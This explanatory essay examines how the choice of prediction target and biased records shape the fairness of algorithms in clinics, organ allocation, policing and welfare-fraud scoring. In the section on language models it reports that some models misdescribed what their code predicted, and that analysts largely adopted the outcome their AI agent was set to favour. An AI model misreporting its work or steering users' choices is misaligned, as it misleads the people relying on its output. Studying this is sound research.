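Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. With the usual scheduling method, which weighs patients' waiting against the clinic's overtime and idle time, Black patients waited about 30 percent longer than other patients. Longer waits may discourage people from coming back, which would raise their predicted risk of missing appointments and lead the clinic to double-book them again.

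The researchers kept the predictions and changed the objective of the scheduling program that used them. Instead of the waiting time of all patients, the new objective counted the waiting time of whichever racial group waited longest. In simplified form, the program had to

minimise max(W₁, W₂) + a × overtime + b × idle time

where W₁ and W₂ are the two groups' average waits, and a and b are the weights on the clinic's own costs. As long as one group waits longer, shortening the other group's wait does nothing to reduce the first term. The program therefore has a reason to keep rearranging appointments until the waits are about equal. In the researchers' tests, the racial gap disappeared with no significant increase in the total cost of the schedule.

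That is a better trade-off than in the care-management models, where choosing sicker patients meant finding fewer of the expensive ones. It was possible because many schedules cost a clinic nearly the same, and some treat patients much more equally than others. But the waits were calculated from simulated schedules, not measured in a clinic that had adopted the method. A clinic would also have to use patients' race when arranging appointments, which some patients and lawyers might reject.

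The new objective also does not address why patients miss appointments. The playbook by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues distinguishes patients who choose not to come from those who cannot, for example because they lack transport. Records of missed appointments usually don't separate these groups. Sharing the waiting more equally is fairer to patients who struggle to attend, but a lift to the clinic might help them more.

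### When the new target brings a new unfairness

Each of these projects started from a harmful disparity and reduced it, at least on paper. Britain's score for allocating livers shows that a well-meant target can also create a disparity.

Before 2018, the United Kingdom mostly offered donated livers to regional transplant centres, which gave priority to the patients in greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, then introduced a national scheme based on a Transplant Benefit Score. For each available liver, a computer estimates how long each suitable patient would live with and without the transplant. The liver goes first to the patient with the largest difference. Unlike the care-management score, this score is meant to estimate the benefit of treatment directly. Its aim of saving as many years of life as possible is hard to fault.

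The difficulty is that the score counts only the first five years:

benefit = expected years alive in the next five with the transplant − expected years alive in the next five without it

Consider two invented patients with equally severe liver disease.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, with transplant | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Years alive in the next five, without transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
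| Benefit according to the score | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Remaining lifetime with transplant | 31 | 14 |
| Remaining lifetime without transplant | 6 | 3 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 25 | 11 |

Most people who receive a liver survive for five years, so the first row hardly differs between patients, and the ranking depends mainly on who is likely to die soon without a transplant. Older people are more likely to die soon, even when their liver disease is no worse, so they score higher. The scores don't include the decades that a younger patient could gain after the fifth year.

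In *Algorithms are deciding who gets organ transplants* (Financial Times, 2023), Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) compared the score with standard measures of liver disease severity in patients assessed in Edinburgh. It found that the score favoured older patients over younger ones who were equally ill, and reported that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients.

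The main evidence for the scheme is a significant fall in deaths among people waiting for a liver. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), a team that included NHS Blood and Transplant's own statisticians, reported it in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which covers the scheme's first two years. They also found that patients lived longer after joining the waiting list, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but these were the results the scheme's designers wanted. Attia and colleagues also accept that short-term deaths on the list fell, and that death rates became more equal across age groups.

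So the critics and the authority disagree more about what the score should do than about what it does. Counting 20 years instead of five would give more weight to a young patient's future, but it would disadvantage older patients, some of whom would die waiting. It would also require predictions about people who received their livers decades ago, when treatment was different. As of late 2024, NHS Blood and Transplant was still using the five-year score.

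## Can a new target make up for biased data?

The hospital that ranked patients by cost could rank them by chronic conditions instead, because it had recorded both. A police force that wants to predict crime cannot replace arrests with crimes as its target in the same way, because nobody has a complete record of who committed them. If the records themselves are distorted, a new target taken from them may be distorted too.

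The influential *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes five ways a model can discriminate without anybody intending it, as Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises it. The choice of target is only one of them. Staff may have labelled the past examples unfairly, as when St. George's taught its program to copy prejudiced admissions decisions. The records may cover some groups much more closely than others. The features may be too crude, so that a landlord who knows only a tenant's postcode treats reliable and unreliable tenants in the same area alike. Innocent-looking features may also reveal that someone belongs to a legally protected group.

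Deleting such features is rarely straightforward. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that accurate prediction often requires information that correlates with race or sex, and that there is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes too strong. A landlord who had the model predict hardship instead of arrears would have a better target, but would still be training it on the same postcodes and uneven records.

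### Prediction as a mirror

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that risk scores in criminal justice, like all predictions, assume that the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. If the predicted event happened more often to Black people than to White people in the past, an accurate model will predict it more often for Black people. Judges' hunches rely on the past too, so removing the algorithm would leave the problem in place and might make it harder to see.

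Most tools described as predicting crime actually predict arrest. Most crimes don't lead to an arrest. In 2017, according to the FBI, police cleared 45.6 percent of violent offences and 17.6 percent of property offences by arrest. Mayson calculates that, relative to population, police arrested Black Americans at least twice as often as White Americans for every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness, and about seven times as often for murder and robbery.

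Such a gap has two possible causes, and people who argue about biased scores often assume one without saying so. Police may arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, as they do for marijuana, which Black and White Americans use at similar rates. Or the groups may commit a particular crime at different rates because of their circumstances rather than any innate tendency. White men, for example, commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. A better target could remove a gap caused by uneven policing, but if the groups offend at different rates, any accurate target will reproduce the gap.

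### Two districts

Suppose the districts of North and South each have 1,000 residents. In each district, 100 residents, or 10 percent, have a certain outcome, such as committing an offence or falling into serious hardship. Officials record 30 percent of these cases in North and 60 percent in South, so their data show rates of 3 percent and 6 percent.

An organisation can act on 300 people. It knows only where people live, so it divides the 300 between the districts in proportion to recorded events and picks people at random within each district.

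| | North | South | Each district, if records were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Selected, with the event | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Selected, without the event | 90 | 180 | 135 |
| Missed, with the event | 90 | 80 | 85 |

If the event is an offence and the organisation investigates everyone it selects, it investigates 180 innocent people in South, 45 more than if the records had been complete. If the event is hardship and the organisation offers help, South does well, but only 10 people in hardship in North get an offer instead of 15. The bias remains when the use changes from punitive to supportive, but it harms people in North instead of people in South.

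Ranking people by score would make the imbalance much worse. Everyone in South would score 6 percent and everyone in North 3 percent, so all 300 places would go to South, and none of the 100 people in hardship in North would get help. The organisation's overall success rate would not reveal this, because the true rates are equal and about 30 of the 300 people selected would have had the event however the places were divided.

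The change of use may still be worth making, because an unnecessary investigation is usually worse than a missed offer of help. Its value also depends on which group the data under-records. Police tend to over-record crime in poor and minority neighbourhoods, so using arrest data to offer support would send extra help to people whom the old system treated badly. In the care-management programme, however, the data under-recorded Black patients' needs, so supportive use gave the disadvantaged group less help.

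This strengthens Mayson's proposal that the usual response to a high score should be support, such as housing, training or treatment, even though she thinks prediction reproduces inequality. A higher false positive rate among Black defendants would then matter less, and the support might reduce the disadvantage that leads to crime. She accepts that a few people pose such an acute threat that the authorities need to restrain them. But she argues that a score cannot justify any coercion where the data cannot fairly measure the risk of serious crime.

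One of her examples is a federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania, where she once volunteered. It admits only people with a medium-to-high risk of violent reoffending and helps them with jobs, housing, suspended driving licences and the like. Over eleven years, 15 percent of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 percent of similar people outside the programme. The programme's true effect could be much smaller, because the figures come from the judges who run it and people who join may be more determined to stay out of trouble.

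If officials knew how many events they were missing, they could correct the records. Dividing 3 percent by 0.3 and 6 percent by 0.6 gives 10 percent for both districts. But

recorded rate = true rate × share of events recorded

and the data contain only the left-hand side. Officials would see the same 3 and 6 percent if they recorded half of all events everywhere and the true rates were 6 percent in North and 12 percent in South. In that case, South should get twice as much help, and "correcting" the imbalance would be a mistake. A million more records of the same kind would not reveal which explanation was right.

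### How extra information can make a model worse

Let Y be the outcome an organisation cares about, Y′ the outcome it records, and X a person's features. A model trained on the records estimates E[Y′ | X], the average recorded outcome for people with those features, but the organisation wants E[Y | X]. The error from using the wrong label is

E[Y′ | X] − E[Y | X]

In the example, the error is −7 percentage points in North and −4 in South. If it were the same everywhere, every score would be too low by the same amount, and the ranking would still be right. Label bias arises when the error varies systematically with who or where someone is.

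Data scientists often give a model every feature they have, assuming that a useless one does no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a feature can make a model worse when there is label bias. Suppose two people have three past arrests each. One is from North, where police again detect 30 percent of offences, and the other is from South, where they detect 60 percent. Past behaviour only roughly predicts future behaviour, so the numbers of offences we expect from them next year are closer together than the numbers they committed in the past.

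| | North resident | South resident |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Likely past offences | 10 | 5 |
| Expected offences next year | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected arrests next year | 0.48 | 0.72 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding where they live makes the model better at predicting their arrests, but it then ranks the South resident as the greater risk, even though the North resident is likely to commit more offences.

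To state the general result, let s(X) be the score without the extra feature Z, and s(X, Z) the score with it. Both are the best possible predictions of the recorded outcome. Then

E[(s(X, Z) − Y)²] − E[(s(X) − Y)²] ≥ −2 × E[Cov(s(X, Z), Y | X)]

The left-hand side is the increase in squared error, measured against the true outcome, from adding Z. The covariance on the right is negative if, among people who are otherwise alike, the fuller score tends to be higher for those whose true outcome is lower. The right-hand side is then positive, so adding Z must make the model worse. If the score changes linearly with a single extra feature, that feature should be left out when it predicts a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

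An analyst can check only one of those directions, because the true outcome is missing from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, for which they had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, but hurt when they assumed a strong enough effect in the other direction. So an analyst needs some theory of how the records came about, and cannot leave the choice of features to the training algorithm.

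Choosing features carefully can reduce the harm when nobody can change the target. In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, the researchers trained two models to predict cost, using the public synthetic version of the hospital data on care management. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details but keeping current health. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and more Black patients.

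A better target can also make a harmful feature useful. If the model in the example could learn from offences instead of arrests, it could use the neighbourhood to infer that three arrests in North usually mean more offending than three in South. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, makes a similar point about race. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man but a serious warning about a White man. A model that ignores race misses this difference, but one that uses race to predict "any arrest" may just learn that Black men get arrested more.

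### When the police create their own evidence

Biased data can also influence the decisions that produce later data. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average amount of crime. The police pay extra attention to it, so they find more crime there than elsewhere, which seems to justify sending even more officers.

How far this goes depends on how the police use the numbers. Suppose North and South each have 100 offences a year, and each of a force's 90 officers detects one. With 30 officers in North and 60 in South, the force records 30 and 60 offences. If it allocates next year's officers in proportion to the records, it will send 30 and 60 again. The force will repeat this split every year, and the records will seem to justify it, even if it began by accident.

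If the force instead moves ten officers a year to the district with more recorded crime, the gap grows. After three years, all 90 officers are in South, and North appears to have no crime, although it still has 100 offences. Testing the forecasts against new records would not reveal the mistake, because the forecasts determined where officers looked.

The example assumes that police learn of crimes only by patrolling. In practice, they also hear about crimes from victims and witnesses, whose reports depend less on where officers are. The loop should therefore be weaker for burglary than for drug dealing, which seldom has a victim who calls the police. But these reports do not remove the loop, because people who distrust the police may not report crimes, and many crimes go unreported everywhere.

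Predicting need instead of crime might not break the feedback loop, because support workers who visit South more often will also discover more hardship there. If their help works, some of that hardship will disappear from the records, which creates a different problem.

### When help hides the need for it

Suppose the landlord has offered debt advice for several years, mostly to tenants who had recently lost a job. Of 100 such tenants, 80 received advice, and 8 of them fell into arrears. Of the 20 who received none, 10 fell into arrears, so the records contain 18 cases among the 100. Another 100 tenants had once paid late but had kept their jobs. None received advice, and 20 fell into arrears.

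A model trained on all these records would estimate the risk at 20 percent for the late payers and 18 percent for the job losers, whose estimate is lower because the advice worked. A landlord who then moved the advice from the job losers to the late payers would withdraw it from people whose risk without it is about 50 percent.

This is decision dependency: past decisions shaped the outcomes that the model learns from. Let T be 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for those who did not, and let Y(0) be the outcome a person would have without it. Training on everyone gives

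E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0]

For the job losers, this is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. But someone deciding whom to advise needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without advice.

The usual remedy is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out when this works:

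E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the decision to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The second assumes that an untreated person's recorded outcome really is their outcome without treatment. The data must also include untreated people with every combination of features for which the model has to make predictions, and treating one person must not affect another's outcome.

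Under these assumptions, the 20 job losers who got no advice show that the risk without advice is 50 percent. An analyst can get the same answer from the whole dataset by giving each of these 20 a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that they stand in for all 100 job losers. The analyst can also train a model on everyone with T as a feature, then set T to 0 when making predictions.

The first assumption is the most likely to fail. If the adviser noticed that some tenants sounded desperate and saw them first, the tenants left without advice were in less trouble than their records suggest, and the risk for the whole group is above 50 percent. No calculation can recover what staff noticed but did not write down. And if every tenant who lost a job had received advice, there would be no cases without advice to learn from.

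The problem is worse when the decision prevents the outcome from being seen at all. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose it lends to 60 of 100 applicants and 6 of those borrowers default. Without assumptions about the other 40, the default rate if all 100 had received loans could be anything from 6 to 46 percent.

Missing outcomes for refused applicants do not always prevent an audit. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use one common measure of accuracy and one of fairness between two groups. They show that a regulator can sometimes construct an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. To get a single answer to how accurate or fair a rule can be, the regulator must also assume that refused applicants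 would have behaved like accepted ones with the same features.

### Do language models choose the right target?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, and may let the model choose the target too. In an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, 92 percent of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

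Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with decision dependency. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction problem, a list of variables and ten rows of data. The tasks were to predict which children would be reported to a child-protection hotline again, how much patients' care would cost, and what jobseekers would earn. In each case, an earlier decision to investigate, enrol or train people had affected some of the outcomes. They varied the amount of guidance and collected 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the models' code used an accepted method for predicting what would happen without the intervention.

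| Guidance | Models | Child protection | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | 5 newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | 6 older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | 5 newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | 6 older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | 5 newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

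The newer models, which the researchers tested in September 2026, can evidently use the method. They applied it almost every time the prompt included a few sentences about how the predictions would be used. Without those sentences, they usually predicted the recorded outcome, which appeared to be the task. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, produced 31 of the 34 correct child-protection responses. Familiarity may partly explain the high employment scores, because that dataset is well known in research on cause and effect.

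The health-care figure probably matters least, although it looks the worst. Only about 0.9 percent of patients in those records had enrolled in the programme, so the programme's effect on most predictions would be small. Using cost to measure need is likely to be a much bigger error, which the study's remedy does not correct.

The newer models often described the problem but left it in the code, as they did in 57 percent of the child-protection responses written without guidance. Most of these responses warned that the code did not predict what would happen without an intervention, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake. Some responses from older models were more misleading. One said that its scoring model would rank children by their risk "if a case were not screened in", although the training data included children whom the agency had investigated.

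Code that uses the right method can still give a wrong answer if the method's assumptions fail. When the researchers told the models to train only on untreated people, only 2.4 percent of the older models' responses with correct code named any assumption behind this approach, compared with 21.1 percent of the newer models'. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six older models in the study, grade all the responses, including its own. They checked samples of the grades by hand but did not run the code or observe analysts using it, so the study does not show how often a real agency would have ended up with a bad score.

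### Testing for the wrong prediction

A bad target can go unnoticed because organisations usually test a model against the outcome they trained it on. St. George's program would have passed this test easily because it copied past admissions decisions well. Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (January 2026) proposed also checking whether a model predicts something it should not.

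For an admissions score, the analyst chooses one or more reasonable measures of success, such as grades or finding a job after graduation. The analyst also names an outcome that would be an improper target, such as gender. The test adjusts the score separately to fit each outcome, so that the result does not depend merely on how common each one is, and then compares the average errors. The score passes if there is strong statistical evidence that

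average error in predicting gender > average error in predicting each measure of success

Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. A questionnaire meant to detect depression, for instance, should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety.

In Coston's admissions example, the score passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing on race does not prove that the score was really predicting race. A score passes only if there is enough evidence in its favor, so a failure may only mean that the evidence was too weak. Coston argues that a failure should still lead developers to question their target, their data, and whether the task suits prediction at all. A fairness constraint, by contrast, could improve a model's statistics without changing its target.

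A pass also has limits, because it covers only the improper outcome that somebody thought to name, and the measures of success may themselves be biased. A score based on enough information about individual residents might predict recorded hardship better than it predicts whether someone lives in North or South. It would then pass, even though officials had recorded only 30 of the 100 people in North who were in hardship.

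### Which faults need new data?

A new target works best when the organisation already holds a more accurate record of the same people. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's records, which can help an organisation with several such records compare them before training. Existing records can also repair decision dependency if staff left enough comparable people unhelped, because the model can then predict what would happen to each person without help.

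Replacing arrests with convictions would achieve much less, because a conviction usually starts with an arrest, so uneven policing affects both. Predicting only arrests for violent crime might be better. Mayson cites researchers who think that racial differences in those arrests reflect real differences in offending, though she takes no position on this. But arrests for violent crime are rarer, which makes them harder to predict.

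If every available outcome depends on the same uneven attention, someone has to collect new data in a different way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mention two studies that did. One used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that concentrating police in certain areas had led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for White people doing the same thing. The other used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

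Even a sample of new data too small to train a model can show how far the recorded outcome is from the true one. If officials surveyed 400 randomly chosen residents in each of the two districts and got honest answers, they would know each district's rate of hardship to within about three percentage points. That would usually be enough to tell whether the true rates were 10 percent in both or 6 percent in North and 12 percent in South. If the rates were equal, officials could correct the scores. If South's rate were higher, the scores would already rank the districts correctly. An accurate target would still give South higher scores, and officials could reduce the gap only by reducing hardship there.

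## Have welfare-fraud scores been made fair by changing what they aim at?

A welfare agency, unlike a police force, can pick files at random, check them thoroughly, and learn how often it pays people the wrong amount. That should make it easier to build a fair score. Amsterdam and the French family-benefits fund have both tried to build one. Amsterdam adjusted the training of a new score until its mistakes looked evenly spread. The French fund rebuilt an old score and presents the new version as a way to find money owed to claimants as well as money they must repay.

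### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to flag applications for social assistance, the Dutch minimum income, for closer review before approval. The city wanted to catch mistakes before it paid out money that people would later have to return, and it hoped to investigate fewer applicants overall. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from migrant families. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, and published *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

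The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of past addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which might have been proxies for them. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating.

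In the city's tests, this first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) sets out a standard version of the method. Suppose the records cover 500 migrants and 500 other applicants, and investigators found a problem with 250 of the migrants and 150 of the others. The overall rate is 40 percent, so at equal rates there would be 200 problem cases in each group. The weight for each kind of case is the number there would be at equal rates, divided by the number in the records.

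| | In the records | At equal rates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Migrants, no problem | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Others, problem found | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |
| Others, no problem | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |

Training then has to

minimise (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. The target is the same as before, but the model learns as if migrants and others had equal rates of problems. That is a sensible correction if the gap arose because staff had investigated migrants more readily or judged them more harshly. If the gap was real, the weights make the model worse at finding problems.

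On past data, the reweighted model treated the groups much more evenly. But when the city tried it on real applications in a three-month pilot in 2023, the original bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than applicants of other nationalities, and women more often than men. It would also have sent more people to investigation than caseworkers did, without being better at finding applications with problems.

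Some of the reversal may have been chance, because a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in each group. But reweighting balances only the training records, and new applicants may differ from them. Amsterdam's records came from cases that staff had already chosen to investigate, so they were a poor guide to applicants in general. A fairness constraint would have had the same weakness, because it also limits the gap only in the training data.

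In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the Smart Check project. The city could not show that the score was fairer or more effective than its staff. Its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check well before the pilot. Some members objected to the suspicion behind it, which changing the score's weights could not have addressed. Amsterdam had changed how evenly the score's mistakes were distributed, but the people it flagged were still investigated.

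### Why one score cannot satisfy every measure of fairness

Amsterdam judged its model mainly by how often it wrongly flagged people in each group. Other measures are also reasonable, and improving one can worsen another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group have made a mistake, and 150 of 1,000 in another. A score flags 240 people in the first group and 120 in the second. In both groups, half of the flags are correct and the score catches 40 percent of the mistakes. The groups are equal on those two measures, but the score wrongly flags 17 percent of the people without a mistake in the first group (120 of 700) and 7 percent in the second (60 of 850).

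Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group with a mistake, v the share of flags that are right, and c the share of mistakes that the score catches. For every person in the group, there are cp correct flags and cp(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without a mistake gives

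false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If p differs between two groups, an imperfect score cannot have the same v, the same c and the same false positive rate in both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a score of, say, 30 percent means a 30 percent risk in every group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in every group, and so is the average among people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in every group.

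These formulas use recorded rates, which may differ between groups only because officials detect more mistakes in one of them. Where the difference is real, an agency has to decide which inequality matters most, and that depends on whether a flag leads to an investigation or to help.

### Whom the French score flagged

France's national family-benefits fund, CNAF, oversees 101 local offices that pay housing benefit, child benefits, the minimum income and other support to 13.8 million households. CNAF reported that 4 million checks in 2021 found 740,000 overpayments, 351,000 underpayments and 43,000 frauds. The checks therefore found about half as many underpayments as overpayments, and fraud in about 1 percent of cases.

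The fund uses a score between 0 and 1 to help choose whom to check. The version it used until the end of 2025 was built in 2018 from data up to March 2017. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, the fund scores every household each month and gives inspectors a list ranked from highest score to lowest. Inspectors may also consider other factors, such as how to plan a day of home visits.

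The clearest evidence on whom the score flagged concerns single parents. It comes from CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with members of the fund's ethics committee. The first figure in the table is an estimate calculated from the others. Among single parents, 31 percent have a long overpayment, meaning one of at least €600 over at least six months, compared with 18 percent of all claimants.

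| Group of households | Share who are single parents |
|---|---|
| All claimants | about 16% |
| Those with a long overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

Single parents have more overpayments, so any accurate score would flag them more often. But ranking magnifies the difference, as it did in the example of the two districts. If the fund checked people in proportion to their risk, single parents would make up 27 percent of those checked. Their actual share is much higher because inspectors start at the top of the list. According to the minutes, they check almost everyone in the top 1 percent.

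A check can be unpleasant even if it finds nothing. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 court brief by the French digital-rights group and its allies, describes how inspectors may visit a claimant's home, read any document there, question neighbours and count the toothbrushes. The brief quotes the sociologist Vincent Dubois, who found in a study for the fund that inspectors tended to treat a high score as a presumption of fraud. One staff member described the attitude as "if I'm here, there must be something", which the inspector then has to find.

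The score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, including 46 percent of all home visits. As the fund points out, that is less than 1 percent of its 31.5 million checks that year, but 92 percent of the total were automatic corrections, made when another agency's data disagreed with the fund's. Of the cases the score led inspectors to, they classed 7 percent as fraud.

### Is underpayment part of the target?

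The model the fund introduced in January 2026 identifies households likely to have an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. The press kit, CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), states this target just after describing the model as a tool for correcting errors, limiting overpayments and identifying money owed to claimants. That description suggests a change from catching people out to paying everyone the right amount, but the stated target covers only overpayments.

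The fund's technical account confirms that underpayment is not in the training target. For each household in the training data, the target is

Y = 1 if there is an overpayment of at least €600 in total, lasting at least six months; otherwise Y = 0

A family that the fund owes €2,000 is labelled 0, just like a family that receives the right amount, so the model isn't trained to tell them apart. The target is the same as in the 2018 model, but inflation has reduced the real value of €600, so more households now fall above that threshold.

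Inspectors find underpayments only because they check the whole of any file they open. The fund said much the same about the old score in a 2022 press release, which stated that checks could also reveal money owed to claimants. The release is quoted in a court application published by Amnesty International (2024), one of the organisations suing the fund. The promise to find underpayments therefore does not reflect a new objective.

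The amount of money claimants get back from these particular checks is uncertain. Across all checks in 2024, back-payments made up a quarter of the €1.68 billion the fund corrected, or about €420 million, but most of those checks did not involve the score. The fund plans to track the average and median underpayment that the new model's checks uncover, which would show how valuable this by-product is.

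According to CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), a member of the ethics committee pointed out in October 2025 that errors cause both underpayments and overpayments, while the model targets only overpayments. The fund replied that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90 percent of underpayments, but only 40 percent of overpayments. A search for lasting errors will therefore find mostly overpayments.

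That is a good reason to expect fewer underpayments, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the target. Missing €600 may hurt a family on the minimum income more than overpaying €600 hurts the fund. The fund could have set Y to 1 for a large error in either direction, or given underpayments extra weight because they are rarer. It says it analysed several alternatives before keeping the old target. According to the November minutes, it could not measure how a different threshold, such as €1,000, would change who was flagged without building a new model, which it considered too much work.

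### What did change in 2026

The new model was trained on 12,000 files that the fund had selected at random and checked in 2022 and 2023, so earlier suspicions did not determine who was in the data, as they did in Amsterdam. The fund also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of updating it with the results of its own checks, which prevents the kind of feedback loop described for policing. Inspectors can still miss errors or misjudge a case, but the sample measures overpayments much better than arrests measure crime.

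A reform of the benefits themselves explains why there are two component models. Claimants of the minimum income and the in-work benefit (a top-up to low wages) used to declare their income from scratch every three months. Since March 2025, the fund has filled in most of the form with data from employers and other agencies. Model 1 estimates the risk of a long overpayment under the old system, using 17 variables, and model 2 estimates it under the new one, using 11. Both have the same target. The fund combines them according to how many of the past 24 months fall under each system:

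score = (P₁ × score from model 1 + P₂ × score from model 2) / (P₁ + P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of months. A household with 12 months under each system and scores of 0.5 and 0.3 would get 0.4. By March 2027, only model 2 will count.

Both are logistic regressions, which multiply a household's odds of a long overpayment by a fixed number for each characteristic. The table gives some of these odds ratios, each relative to a reference group with a ratio of 1.

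| Characteristic | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more moves on or off the minimum income in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Repeatedly lowered the income on the pre-filled form | not used | 2.9 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
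| A professional guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An odds ratio of 2.9 means that the odds are 2.9 times as high, although the fund's documents sometimes wrongly describe the risk as 2.9 times as high. If a household's risk would otherwise be 18 percent, its odds would be 18 to 82, or 0.22. Multiplying those odds by 2.9 gives 0.64, which corresponds to a risk of 39 percent.

Many of these characteristics are signs of a complicated life rather than dishonesty. People with unstable incomes have more changes to report and more chances to get one wrong. People with no income have less to misreport, and the fund says its model selects them less often than a random draw would. The last row suggests help with forms prevents mistakes, though people with guardians may also have more stable incomes.

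To reduce the risk of discrimination, the fund left out nationality, gender and address. It also excluded information about earlier checks and about how people used its website. This made little difference to whom the model flags. Single parents make up 43 percent of the people with the top 5 percent of scores in model 1, the same as in the 2018 model, and 40 percent in model 2. The ethics committee noticed this similarity for most of the groups it examined. The fund agreed and explained that the structure of the benefits had not changed much since 2018.

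An internal study from October 2025 looked at other groups. It found that women raising children alone, unemployed people, low-income households and households with a non-EU national were all over-represented among the new model's highest scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief from January 2026. The scores evidently still varied with nationality even though it had been dropped from the inputs.

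These tests measure who gets high scores but don't show how many of those scores are wrong. To compare false positive rates as Amsterdam did, the fund would need to report, for each group, the share of households without a long overpayment that it would flag. Long overpayments occur in 31 percent of single-parent files and about 16 percent of others, so Chouldechova's formula implies that some inequality will remain whatever the fund does. The committee acknowledges in its minutes that no algorithm can meet every standard of fairness and that someone has to choose among them.

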